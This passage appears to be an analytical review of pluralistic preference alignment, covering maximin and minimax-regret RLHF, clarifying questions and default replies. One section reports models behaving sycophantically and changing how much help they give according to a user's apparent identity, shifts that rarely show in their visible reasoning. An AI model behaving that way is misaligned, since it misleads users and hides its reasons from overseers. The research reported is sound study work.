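Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on a single pooled reward must serve a group with distinctive tastes less well than a model trained for that group alone. The guaranteed shortfall grows with how much the group differs from the rest and with the share of annotators outside it. All else being equal, it doubles as the group shrinks from half of all annotators to almost none. This shortfall is a form of regret, but the method they propose maximises the lowest reward instead.

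### What pooling did to the minority

To show the problem with pooling, the researchers trained a single reward model on choices from two groups that GPT-4 simulated. One group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

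| Majority : minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss had already occurred by the time the other group was twice as large. At 10:1, random guessing would have predicted the minority's choices better. A developer who counted every annotator equally would not notice the problem, because accuracy weighted by the groups' actual sizes was 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1.

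The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three pairs of opposing preferences. They used GPT-4 to judge the results on 50 test prompts. Each cell gives the win rates against the original model for the first and second groups in the pair.

| Preferences | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil-level / PhD-level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
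| Concise / very informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The striking gap between 60.0% and 45.1% for the PhD-level group may reflect the mix of annotators as well as the training method. MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fairer comparison is with single-reward training at 1:1. MaxMin-RLHF still did better in that comparison for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. But with 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of those differences is convincing by itself.

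The preferences conflict as worded, because a reply can't be both friendlier and less friendly. But the PhD-level and pupil-level win rates under MaxMin-RLHF add up to 117.5%. They would add up to 100% if every reply that pleased one group more had pleased the other less. Some replies may have beaten the original model for both groups, perhaps because they were clearer or more accurate. Or the model may have been told which group it was answering. The researchers worded each preference as an instruction to "Generate/Choose" a certain kind of response, and if the model received that instruction during the test, it could give each group a different reply.

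In an earlier test with GPT-2, a much smaller model, 80% of annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Single-reward training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The two preferences did not really conflict, since one review could satisfy everyone, so the result resembles a classifier learning to recognise the bird as well as the water.

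### When the minority supplies little data

A group's share of users doesn't matter under maximin, but it still determines how much a developer knows about what the group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review test with minority shares from 1% to 20%. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's scores got worse as its share fell, and the groups' scores were nearly equal only when the minority supplied about 20% of the annotations.

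MaxMin-RLHF trains each group's reward model only on that group's choices. If a minority group makes 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model learns from 100 comparisons, while the majority's learns from 9,900. If the minority has the lowest average reward, training then concentrates on increasing the reward given by the less reliable model.

SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a few features of replies from everyone's choices, then learns how much weight each group gives to each feature. A group's reward for a reply is the weighted sum of the reply's features. Clinicians and anxious patients might both value accuracy, for example, so the clinicians' many choices could help the model recognise an accurate answer for the patients too. The model would still have to learn from the patients' own choices how much a frightening phrase bothers them. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the main term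 in the bound on the error in a group's estimated rewards shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's part of it, which makes that term ten times smaller for a 1% minority.

The experiments compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave positivity a weight of 70% and length a weight of 30%. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority cared mostly about whether the answer taught by asking guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score.

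| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Maximin training with the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics, so both methods left the minority well short of what was possible. Mukherjee and colleagues write that SharedRep-RLHF consistently does better, but MaxMin-RLHF scored higher on mathematics once the minority's share reached 15%. Sharing features seems most useful when a group has too little data for its own reward model. Both experiments also suit the method, because their simulated groups had something in common. The scores cover only the minority, so they don't show what the majority lost.

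Even with good reward models, identifying the lowest-scoring group can take a lot of data. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of comparisons needed. The bound grows with the fourth power of 1/gap, where the gap measures how clearly the lowest-scoring group differs from the others, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by about 16.

They also acknowledge that choices don't determine each group's reward level. To set it, they assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features with no added constant, so a reply whose features are all zero has a reward of zero for every group. This makes the calculation possible, but nothing in the data shows that a clinician and an anxious patient would be equally well off with such a reply.

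### Protecting the group whose choices are hardest to predict

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate reward models by applying group DRO to DPO:

choose π to minimise max_g L_g(π)

Here π is the language model's policy and L_g(π) is its average DPO loss on group g's choices. The loss is high when the policy's implied rewards predict those choices badly. Training raises the weights of groups with high losses, as in group DRO, and corrects for drawing fewer examples from small groups.

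DPO loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the method doesn't need to compare how well off the groups are. But the group with the highest loss, which the method treats as the worst-served, may have little at stake. Suppose the model is given each sender's group and has learned the blood-test utilities perfectly. Its loss on choices between Full and Plain would still be 0.58 for other adults, and 0.19 for clinicians and for anxious people. Other adults prefer Full by only one point, so their choices are less consistent and harder to predict. Training would give them the most weight, although they care least about the result.

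Clinicians and anxious people have equally strong but opposite preferences between Full and Plain. If the model doesn't know which group a user belongs to, any change in the odds of Full and Plain raises the loss for one group, so the best the method can do is leave those odds as they were in the reference policy.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The data ranged from 309 questions for China to 712 for Japan, and they kept a tenth for testing. They treated the most popular answer in a country as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one, so the data did not reflect disagreement within each country. They used a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, because DPO can make a model too certain when the data contains only one choice per pair.

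Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The method raised the weights of two countries that had started with low accuracy.

However, every prompt named the country whose opinion the model should give. The model could therefore answer the same question differently for Japan and Nigeria, which a default policy for unknown users can't do. Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the prompt includes the group, maximin RLHF and ordinary RLHF have the same ideal policy. A model that can give each group its own best reply doesn't have to make one group worse off to help another. In that case, the robust method can help only because a real model has limited data, capacity and training time.

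The researchers used simulations with two groups to separate two reasons for poor service. When the groups differed only in size, giving each example from the smaller group more weight worked almost as well as the robust method. This reweighting had no effect when the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, whereas the robust method helped. In some settings, the squared-error version lowered the highest group loss, which measures how poorly a group's choices are predicted, but chose worse actions for the worst-served group than ordinary training did.

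Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and suggest a compromise:

choose π to minimise (1 − χ) × Σ_g μ_g × L_g(π) + χ × max_g L_g(π)

The developer fixes the group weights μ_g, which add up to 1, and chooses χ between 0 and 1. With χ at 0, the aim is the weighted average across groups, and with χ at 1, it is the result for the worst-served group alone. If five groups have equal weights and χ is 0.5, every group keeps at least 10% of the total weight and the worst-served group can have up to 60%.

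The same compromise works with utilities. In the blood-test example, weighting average utility by 1 − χ and the lowest utility by χ selects Full when χ is below 2/7, Plain between 2/7 and 5/7, and Brief above 5/7. The formula doesn't determine which χ a developer should use, and the researchers leave tuning χ to future work.

### Minimax regret for unknown users

Chidambaram and colleagues designed their method for an assistant that can't tell which type of user it is answering. First they estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, and use DPO to train a separate model for each type. In the standard version of the method, annotators can belong partly to several types, whereas MaxMin-RLHF assigns each person to just one. The type models then serve as the benchmark for regret:

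regret of π for type k = average reward of type k's own model − average reward of π

Both rewards come from type k's own model, through the DPO relation between a reply's reward and how much training raised its probability. Regret doesn't depend on a type's reward level, so the method avoids MaxMin-RLHF's problem, but it still needs a common unit for all the types.

To train one policy for everyone, the researchers used a simplified procedure:

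1. Give every type the same weight.
2. Weight each annotator by the weights of the types that person probably belongs to, and train the policy briefly with DPO on the weighted choices.
3. Calculate the policy's regret for each type.
4. Set each type's new weight according to e^(η × its regret), rescale the weights, and return to step 2.

They ran 20 rounds with η at 0.01. If the increases accumulate, a type with a steady regret of 3.5 ends up with about twice the weight of a type with none. An exact version would need to generate new replies and score them with every type's model at each step, which takes much more computing. In a third version, the developer calculates how often each type's model should answer instead of training a new policy. This produces a lottery between models, with the same drawbacks as the mixture of Full and Plain in the blood-test example.

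The researchers tested the simplified procedure on Mistral 7B with two sets of simulated users. Users in the first set answered survey questions according to the mix of opinions in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. Those in the second chose phrases that matched one of the three simulated personalities from the test of three-way choices. The method sorted each set into four types, so the types in the second set don't correspond exactly to the three personalities. The table lists the regret for each type.

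| Method | Opinion data | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.78, 0, **3.18**, 0 | 0, **4.14**, 0, 1.46 |
| A type's model chosen at random | 2.84, 2.61, **3.54**, 0 | 5.98, **6.26**, 4.44, 4.80 |
| Minimax-regret training | 0, 0, **1.73**, 0 | 0, **3.44**, 0, 1.74 |

On the opinion data, minimax-regret training cut the largest regret by 46% compared with ordinary DPO, and no type did worse. On the personality data, it cut the largest regret by only 17%. Chidambaram and colleagues describe that result as "almost halving the regret values", which is true compared with choosing a model at random but not compared with ordinary DPO. The fourth personality type's regret also rose, from 1.46 under ordinary DPO to 1.74. The rule allows this because 1.74 is still well below the largest regret.

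The researchers don't report the final policy's average reward. We can't calculate it from the regrets, because we would need the sizes of the inferred types, and the method counts negative regret as zero. Regret can be negative because each type's own model maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference, so another policy can earn more reward by moving further.

The benchmark raises a larger doubt, because no user rated the final replies and the regrets depend on how well the type models learned what each type wanted. On the personality data, even the models trained on three-way choices were right only about 60% of the time. A reply with zero regret under such a model could still be far from the best one available for the user.

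### Regret when the reward model is wrong

A developer may also want protection against errors in the reward model. If training continues long enough, the language model can find replies that the reward model overrates, so the learned reward keeps rising while the quality of the replies falls. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares maximin and minimax regret as solutions to this problem.

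For each prompt, they consider every set of rewards whose differences from the estimated rewards add up to no more than δ. The maximin version chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those possibilities. The minimax-regret version compares the policy with the best one for the same possible rewards. If π_i is the probability of giving response i and r_i is its estimated reward, the largest regret is

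δ + max_i (r_i − δ × π_i) − Σ_j π_j × r_j

In the worst case, the whole error falls on one response, whose true reward is δ higher than estimated. This does the most damage when that response already had a high estimated reward but the policy rarely gives it.

Suppose the estimated rewards are the average utilities from the blood-test example, 7.8 for Full, 6.6 for Plain and 4.1 for Brief, and δ is 3. Minimax regret gives Full with probability 0.7 and Plain with probability 0.3. Maximin gives Full and Plain with probability 0.5 each, because it guards against an error in the estimate for whichever response it gives more often and ignores Full's higher estimate. If δ is below 1.2, both rules always give Full. As δ becomes very large, the minimax-regret policy approaches an equal chance of every possible response, including the bad ones.

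In practice, Wang and colleagues add a small bonus to the reward during training. They compared methods by the highest score each reached on a stronger reward model that stood in for human judgment.

| Training method | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | 1.27 |
| PPO, an older form | 1.20 |
| Maximin | 0.79 |

In this direct comparison of the two worst-case rules on a language model, maximin did worse than using no protection. The comparison provides little evidence about protecting groups, though. Wang and colleagues' model allows users to have different rewards, but only the average across users affects the result. A policy could therefore have low regret by this measure and still give anxious people no benefit.

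### Real raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more sensitive or emotionally aware than liberals did.

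The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. Training on women's ratings instead of men's reduced the toxicity of replies by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of black participants' had a similar effect. The choice of raters therefore affects what a model learns, but only modestly.

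How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. The table shows how much each approach reduced toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Majority voting probably did worse than keeping every rating because it discards useful information. If two raters find a reply harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the third rating affects the average but not the majority vote. Keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many examples as keeping one per reply, which could explain part of its lead. But averaging worked almost as well with only one rating per reply, so the number of examples is a less likely explanation.

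Ali and colleagues didn't train a model by either worst-case rule. GPT-4o-mini scored all the trained models' replies, so the results don't show whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings. To calculate a group's regret, researchers would need that group's own judgment of the replies.

### Has anyone compared all three rules?

None of these studies tested all three rules on the same real users.

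| Study | Training compared | Source of preferences | Model told the group? | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Maximin, pooled | GPT-4 | Possibly | GPT-4's judgments |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Two forms of maximin | Scoring formulas | No | The same formulas |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Lowest worst-group loss, pooled | National surveys | Yes | Predicting popular answers |
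| Chidambaram and colleagues | Minimax regret, pooled | Simulated users | No | The models' implied rewards |
| Wang and colleagues | Both worst-case rules, pooled | No separate groups | No | A stronger reward model |
| Ali and colleagues | Pooled, one group at a time | 1,095 people | No | GPT-4o-mini's scores |

The comparisons between groups also omit the expected-utility rule. The usual baseline is pooled training, which can miss the reply with the highest average utility. In the panic-attack version of the blood-test example, a minimax-regret method would beat that baseline, but so would a method that calculated average utility correctly. When a worst-case method beats pooled training, the gain may come from learning each group's preferences separately rather than from the worst-case rule.

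Researchers could separate the two effects by training one reward model per group and using those models to train three policies. The first policy would maximise the average reward weighted by group size, the second would maximise the lowest group's reward, and the third would minimise the largest regret. The rewards would have to be comparable between groups, which would require evidence beyond people's choices. New members of each group would then rate replies that the policies generated without any information about the user. Measuring a difference of 5 percentage points between two win rates, with a standard error of 2.5 points, would require about 800 comparisons per group for each policy. The MaxMin-RLHF test used 50 prompts.

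## When should an assistant ask, infer or let users correct it?

All three rules assume that the assistant can't tell who is writing. Often it could find out by asking first or by looking for clues in the message and the user's account. It could also send a reply and let users correct it if it doesn't suit them. A question is worth asking when the answer would change the reply enough to justify taking everyone's time. A default can take less effort than a question, provided the people it suits badly are able to correct it.

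### What is a question worth?

Suppose the assistant asks everyone who sends the blood-test message whether the result is making them anxious, and everyone answers truthfully. It can then send Brief to anxious people and Full to the rest, so each type gets its best reply and the average rises from 7.8 to 8.3. The gain of 0.5 equals Full's average regret. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) notes the general rule that the expected regret of the best available action equals the value of learning everything relevant before acting.

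Under the expected-utility rule, the assistant should therefore ask only if the question lowers each user's utility by less than 0.5 points. Of 1,000 senders, 900 would have received Full anyway, so they spend time on the question and gain nothing. The other 100 gain 5 points each.

An assistant following minimax regret asks much more readily. If asking lowers each sender's utility by c, everyone ends up c short of their best outcome, so the largest regret is c. The best single response, Plain, has a largest regret of 3, so the assistant asks whenever c is below 3. If c is 2, it would still ask all 1,000 people, and their average utility would be 6.3, lower than with Plain and no question. Under maximin, the assistant compares 5 − c, the anxious group's utility after a question, with the 4 that Brief guarantees, so it asks only if c is below 1.

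Most questions reveal less than the sender's exact type. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use the standard formula for their value, which in this case is

value = Σ P(answer) × (highest average utility given that answer) − highest average utility now

Suppose the assistant asks "Are you a clinician?" instead. Clinicians should get Full. Among everyone else, Full averages 6.9 and Plain 6.4, so they should get Full too. The answer doesn't change which reply is best, so the question has no value under the expected-utility rule.

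Many methods choose the question that removes the most uncertainty, so they would choose the useless question about profession. Its answer carries 0.88 bits of information because the split is 30/70, while the answer about anxiety carries only 0.47 because the split is 10/90. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises information gain because it can favour questions that have no bearing on the task.

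When people decide whether to ask, they seem to weigh how unsure they are against how many options they would otherwise have to list. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' first experiment, 125 people imagined being, for example, a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only cocktails or only soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. When the menu was long, people asked more often if they had no idea which kind of drink the customer wanted. When it was short, being unsure made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list everything.

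The second experiment, with 118 people, used requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask which cabinet. The rating rose by about 20 points when there were two cabinets instead of one, but a third cabinet didn't raise it further. Making a mistake more serious, for instance by replacing the cabinet with a door that had to be broken down, had a smaller effect of about 4 points.

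### False answers and repeated questions

Someone may deny being anxious out of embarrassment, or because they believe the full answer will calm them down. If half of the anxious people say no, the question is worth only 0.25 on average. An anxious person's expected regret is then 2.5 plus the loss from asking, so under minimax regret the assistant asks only if that loss is below 0.5. If every anxious person might say no, a "no" is no evidence. Plain therefore remains the best reply after a "no", and asking only adds a loss.

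The assistant could avoid the personal question by offering a choice between a technical explanation and a short summary. That is less intrusive, but people will choose the reply they expect to like, and an anxious person might well choose the technical one. There is a good case for respecting that choice, since the utility of 0 in the table is only the developer's estimate and the person may know something the developer doesn't. But if the developer does respect it, asking no longer yields the full 0.5.

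The calculation also changes when a user sends several similar messages. If the assistant remembers the answer, one question can serve them all, and over ten messages it is worth asking if its penalty is below 5 points. If the assistant remembers nothing, a question with a penalty of 0.4 points passes the expected-utility test every time, yet a clinician who sends ten messages loses 4 points and gains nothing. Memory works better for facts that rarely change. A nurse will probably still be a nurse next year, but someone who was frightened by a test result on Monday may be fine by Friday.

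*Value of Information* (2026) gives a simple rule for choosing which question to ask and when to stop asking. The assistant subtracts the burden of asking each candidate question from the question's value, asks the one with the highest positive result, and answers as soon as no result is positive. An assistant that looks only one question ahead can miss a question that is useless by itself but makes the next one valuable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method.

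### How well do assistants ask?

Older chatbots rarely asked clarifying questions. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 600 real requests and found that more than 23% lacked information needed for a good answer. GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly, or hedged by covering many possibilities in one long reply. The researchers suspect that training caused this. Raters who judge a single reply see a clarifying question but not the better answer it would have led to, so they may prefer an immediate answer, even a wrong or rambling one.

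More reasoning alone doesn't solve this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave ambiguous questions to GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" level it asked very few clarifying questions. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer. Their method, REVOIR, explicitly estimates whether a question is worth asking. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to each candidate question and estimates how much better the final reply would be than one given without asking. The assistant asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

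They tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as cooking an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56–59% |
| REVOIR, without examples | 50–52% |
| A model trained specifically to ask in this task | 44% |

With examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the specially trained model. Without examples, it roughly matched an assistant that always asks, while asking about one-eleventh as many questions. Much of REVOIR's lead came from the examples, so part of its success comes from a better prior rather than better questions. All the users were language models following instructions, and they answered every question.

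Pranav M R and colleagues did test real people. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask users about the picture they want from an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and fifteen details, and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, up from 28% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14%, about the same as before training, so it had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better.

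In the preregistered study that followed, 76 people each saw six pictures and tried to have them recreated. They wrote a request, then answered as many questions as they liked, up to fifteen.

| Average per picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Gain in similarity to the original picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
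| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |

People got better pictures from fewer questions, but each question was about 21 words longer and took a longer answer, so counting questions understates the effort involved. The advantage was clear for people who answered three to five questions, but no measure showed a significant difference for those who answered none or only one. It may therefore not carry over to an ordinary chat, where a user may tolerate only one question. Participants could also look at the target picture throughout, so they always knew the right answer, whereas a user asked how much detail they want about a blood test may not know.

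### Who can correct a default?

Asking first interrupts every user, whereas correcting a default takes effort only from those who want something else. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* recommends asking when an assistant is unsure which of two people named Bill to call, because calling the wrong person is worse than a moment's delay. An assistant need not ask how long a summary should be, since the user can just request another if the length is wrong.

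Suppose clinicians and other adults can correct the blood-test default by asking for more detail, which lowers their score by 1. Anxious people can't correct it, because they can't unread a frightening answer, and under Plain they may not realise that a shorter one would have been better for them. A clinician who gets Plain asks for more and ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. One of the other adults who gets Plain ends up with 7 whether or not they ask for more.

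| Default | Clinicians | Other adults | Anxious people | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Plain | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Brief | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7.4 | 1 |

When nobody could correct the assistant, Brief was the worst default by both average utility and regret. With correction, it is the minimax-regret choice, and its average utility is only 0.4 below Full's. Asking everyone would have the same largest regret and a slightly lower average, 7.3, if a question lowered utility as much as a correction does. The order of the three defaults changed because the people whom Brief serves badly can correct it, unlike those whom Full serves badly.

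The case for Brief is stronger when correcting it is easier. Brief averages 8.3 − 0.9k, where k is the loss from having to make a correction, so it beats Full when k is below about 0.56. A short summary with a link to the technical detail might bring k that low. If k were 0.3, Brief would average 8.03. But anxious people can click the link too, and if half of them did, the average would drop to 7.77, just below Full's.

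The most cautious-looking reply is not always the right default. An earlier example added a few people who need treatment the same day but would ignore a referral, for whom Full is worth 5, Plain 6 and Brief 1. They won't ask for more detail because they don't know that anything is wrong. Including them makes the largest regret 5 for Full, 2 for Plain and 5 for Brief, so Plain is again the minimax-regret choice. For each group, a developer has to ask whether its members would notice a bad reply, know that a better one was available, and be able to get it before any harm was done.

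In one version of the REVOIR test, simulated users could correct a bad answer. On one small model, REVOIR was the only method that then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total. This was efficient because the simulated users were told what they wanted and objected whenever an answer missed it. An assistant that relied on corrections from real users could go wrong, because the clinicians would correct it but the people due for same-day treatment would not.

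### What pension defaults reveal about silence

Economists have studied this problem most closely in American workplace pensions (401(k) plans), where employees often stay with whatever contribution rate their employer sets. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examined a large financial firm that had required new employees to return a form stating whether they wanted to join. In November 1997 the firm replaced the form with a phone line, and anyone who didn't call stayed out. Initial enrolment had been 28 percentage points higher with the form. Employees hired under the phone system took up to thirty months to reach the savings rates that earlier hires had chosen almost immediately.

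Many of the people who didn't call were therefore not content with the default. They would have joined if the firm had required them to choose, but they hadn't got round to it. (The firm switched from paper to phone at the same time, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.) Likewise, a lack of complaints about an assistant's default doesn't prove that the default suits people.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring a choice works best when people tend to procrastinate and their needs differ widely. If their needs are similar and they procrastinate little, a default in the middle is better. Between these cases, it can be best to set a default deliberately far from what some people want, so that they are dissatisfied enough to change it. A brief default works this way for clinicians. Carroll and colleagues add that a default is better than a forced choice when people know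 less about what is good for them than whoever sets the default, which may be true of many people reading a blood test.

*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401k Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) calculates the best default contribution rate under several explanations of why people stick with defaults, including procrastination, inattention and the effort of opting out. For the firms it studied, the best rate was much the same under each explanation, and was roughly the one that the fewest employees would reject. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2022) finds, however, that if the planner can also require people to choose, the best policy depends on whether their reluctance to opt out reflects a real burden or a mistake.

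They describe each person as acting *as if* opting out had a cost γ. Someone keeps the default when

utility of their best option − utility of the default ≤ γ

But only a share π of that cost may be real, and choice data can reveal γ but not π. Forcing people to choose is the worst possible policy if π is close to 1, because those who keep the default are right to do so, and the best if π is close to 0, because they are losing out through inertia. In the pension data of Goldin and Reck's 2020 draft, forcing a choice stops being the best policy once π passes 8%, or about $160 for the median employee. These figures imply that the typical employee behaves as if changing the contribution rate would cost about $2,000.

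The same ambiguity affects the blood-test example. Suppose other adults who receive Brief never ask for more, so they act as if the burden of correcting it were more than 4 points. If the true burden is 1 point, they each lose 3 points through inertia. Brief's average falls to 5.6 and its largest regret rises to 4, so asking everyone, at a burden of 1 point each, would be far better on both measures. If correcting a reply or answering a question really is a burden of 5 points for them, perhaps because they struggle to write in the assistant's language, a compulsory question would leave them with 3 points instead of 4. In both cases, the developer would see no requests for more. Giving a sample of these users the longer answer and checking whether they understood more would show what they were missing, but not how much of a burden asking for it would have been.

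A forced choice also suits pensions better than conversations. An employee chooses once per job, and the choice affects years of saving. Someone who uses an assistant all day would have to choose dozens of times. It makes more sense to require a choice once, for a lasting setting such as the usual level of detail, and to rely on corrections for the rest.

### How strong must a clue be?

Inference seems to spare the user from both answering a question and correcting a reply, but a clue is useful only if it is strong enough to change the choice. With two other adults for every clinician, the expected-utility rule keeps Full until anxious people make up 5/14 of the senders whose messages contain the clue. If anxious people are 10% of all senders, reaching that share requires a clue at least five times as common in their messages as in everyone else's.

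A message that reads "I can't sleep for worrying about this" may pass that test, but the sender's sex, age or nationality almost certainly won't. Differences between groups can be real but much too small to act on. If 12% of women and 8% of men who sent the message were anxious, for example, the best reply to both would still be Full. An assistant that softened its answers for women would stereotype them and lower the average.

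Even a strong clue about the user can raise the average score very little. Suppose 60% of anxious people write in a worried tone, and so do 10% of everyone else. Of 1,000 senders, 150 sound worried, and 60 of those are anxious. Since that is 40% of the worried-sounding group, all 150 get Plain under the rule. The 60 anxious people gain 180 points in total and the other 90 lose 150, so the average across all 1,000 senders rises from 7.8 to 7.83.

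### What models already infer

Language models make guesses about users whether or not a developer plans for it. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the most likely states of mind behind a message. When users asked for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". When users' questions contained a false belief about cancer, "emotional support" and "seeking reassurance" were among the most common, although those users most needed a correction.

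The researchers then had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as seeking information or being right. In two Llama models, they found patterns of internal activity that tracked these scores, and strengthened or weakened those patterns while the models wrote. Strengthening assumptions, such as that the user wanted emotional support, made replies more validating and more evasive, and weakening them did the opposite. This is good evidence that the assumptions influence the replies and aren't just something the models make up when asked. But the effect on the cancer questions was small, possibly because a model can't correct a false belief if it lacks the medical knowledge.

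An assistant's assumptions about what users want may come from conversations between people, who want different things from each other than from a machine. Cheng and colleagues showed crowdworkers 48 statements that hinted at a wish for reassurance. Workers who judged what the writer wanted from another person chose emotional support or encouragement 94% of the time, compared with 58% for workers who imagined saying the same words to an AI system. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because one group judged somebody else's wishes and the other imagined their own. Even so, a model that reads a question about a blood test as a plea for comfort is using a prior probability of users wanting comfort that nobody at the company chose and that may be well above 10%.

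A name can also change a model's behaviour when it should make no difference. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 users, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities, and ordinary Americans. The models then did tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as grading another reply or predicting their own behaviour in a dilemma. When the user was a well-known person in AI, the models' confidence in those predictions fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points and the grades they gave by 0.11 points out of 10.

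Differences between individual users are much larger than the averages show. On borderline requests, which could be harmless or harmful, Claude Sonnet 5 gave substantive help 8 percentage points more often than average when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it gave substantive help 13 percentage points less often than average. These results reflect how the model responds to a name and are not evidence about either person.

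Zhong and colleagues repeated the self-prediction and grading tasks on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell's identity than with ordinary ones in 22 of the models, and significantly lower in 16. These tasks didn't include borderline requests, so the comparison doesn't show whether other models also vary how much help they give. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned the user's identity in its visible reasoning in fewer than 1% of cases, so a developer who checked only the reasoning would miss nearly all of these shifts.

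### Errors, privacy and a narrower use of clues

Users can decline to answer a question, but they usually can't see an inference, so they can't correct a wrong one. If an assistant stores a note that someone is prone to health anxiety, it could soften its answers about a mortgage months later, or reveal something private to a relative who uses the same account. The blood-test utilities leave out these harms because they count only the quality of one reply. Cheng and colleagues suggest showing people what the model has assumed about them and letting them change it. Some users would be upset, though, to learn what a machine had concluded about their state of mind.

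The same people can also get wrong answers repeatedly, which average accuracy doesn't show. In the example of the worried tone, 90 senders who aren't anxious get a simpler answer than they should. One is a clinician who writes "I'm worried about this potassium level", and she may get too simple an answer every time because that is how she writes.

A weak clue is better used to decide whom to ask. If the assistant asked only the 150 people who sound worried, and each question subtracted 1 point, the 60 anxious ones would gain 300 points in total and the questions would subtract 150. The average would rise to 7.95, compared with 7.83 for acting on the clue directly and 7.3 for asking everyone. The worried-sounding clinician would lose one point instead of three, and nobody would get a different answer because of a guess they couldn't correct. However, the 40 anxious people who write calmly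 would still get Full, each with a regret of 5.

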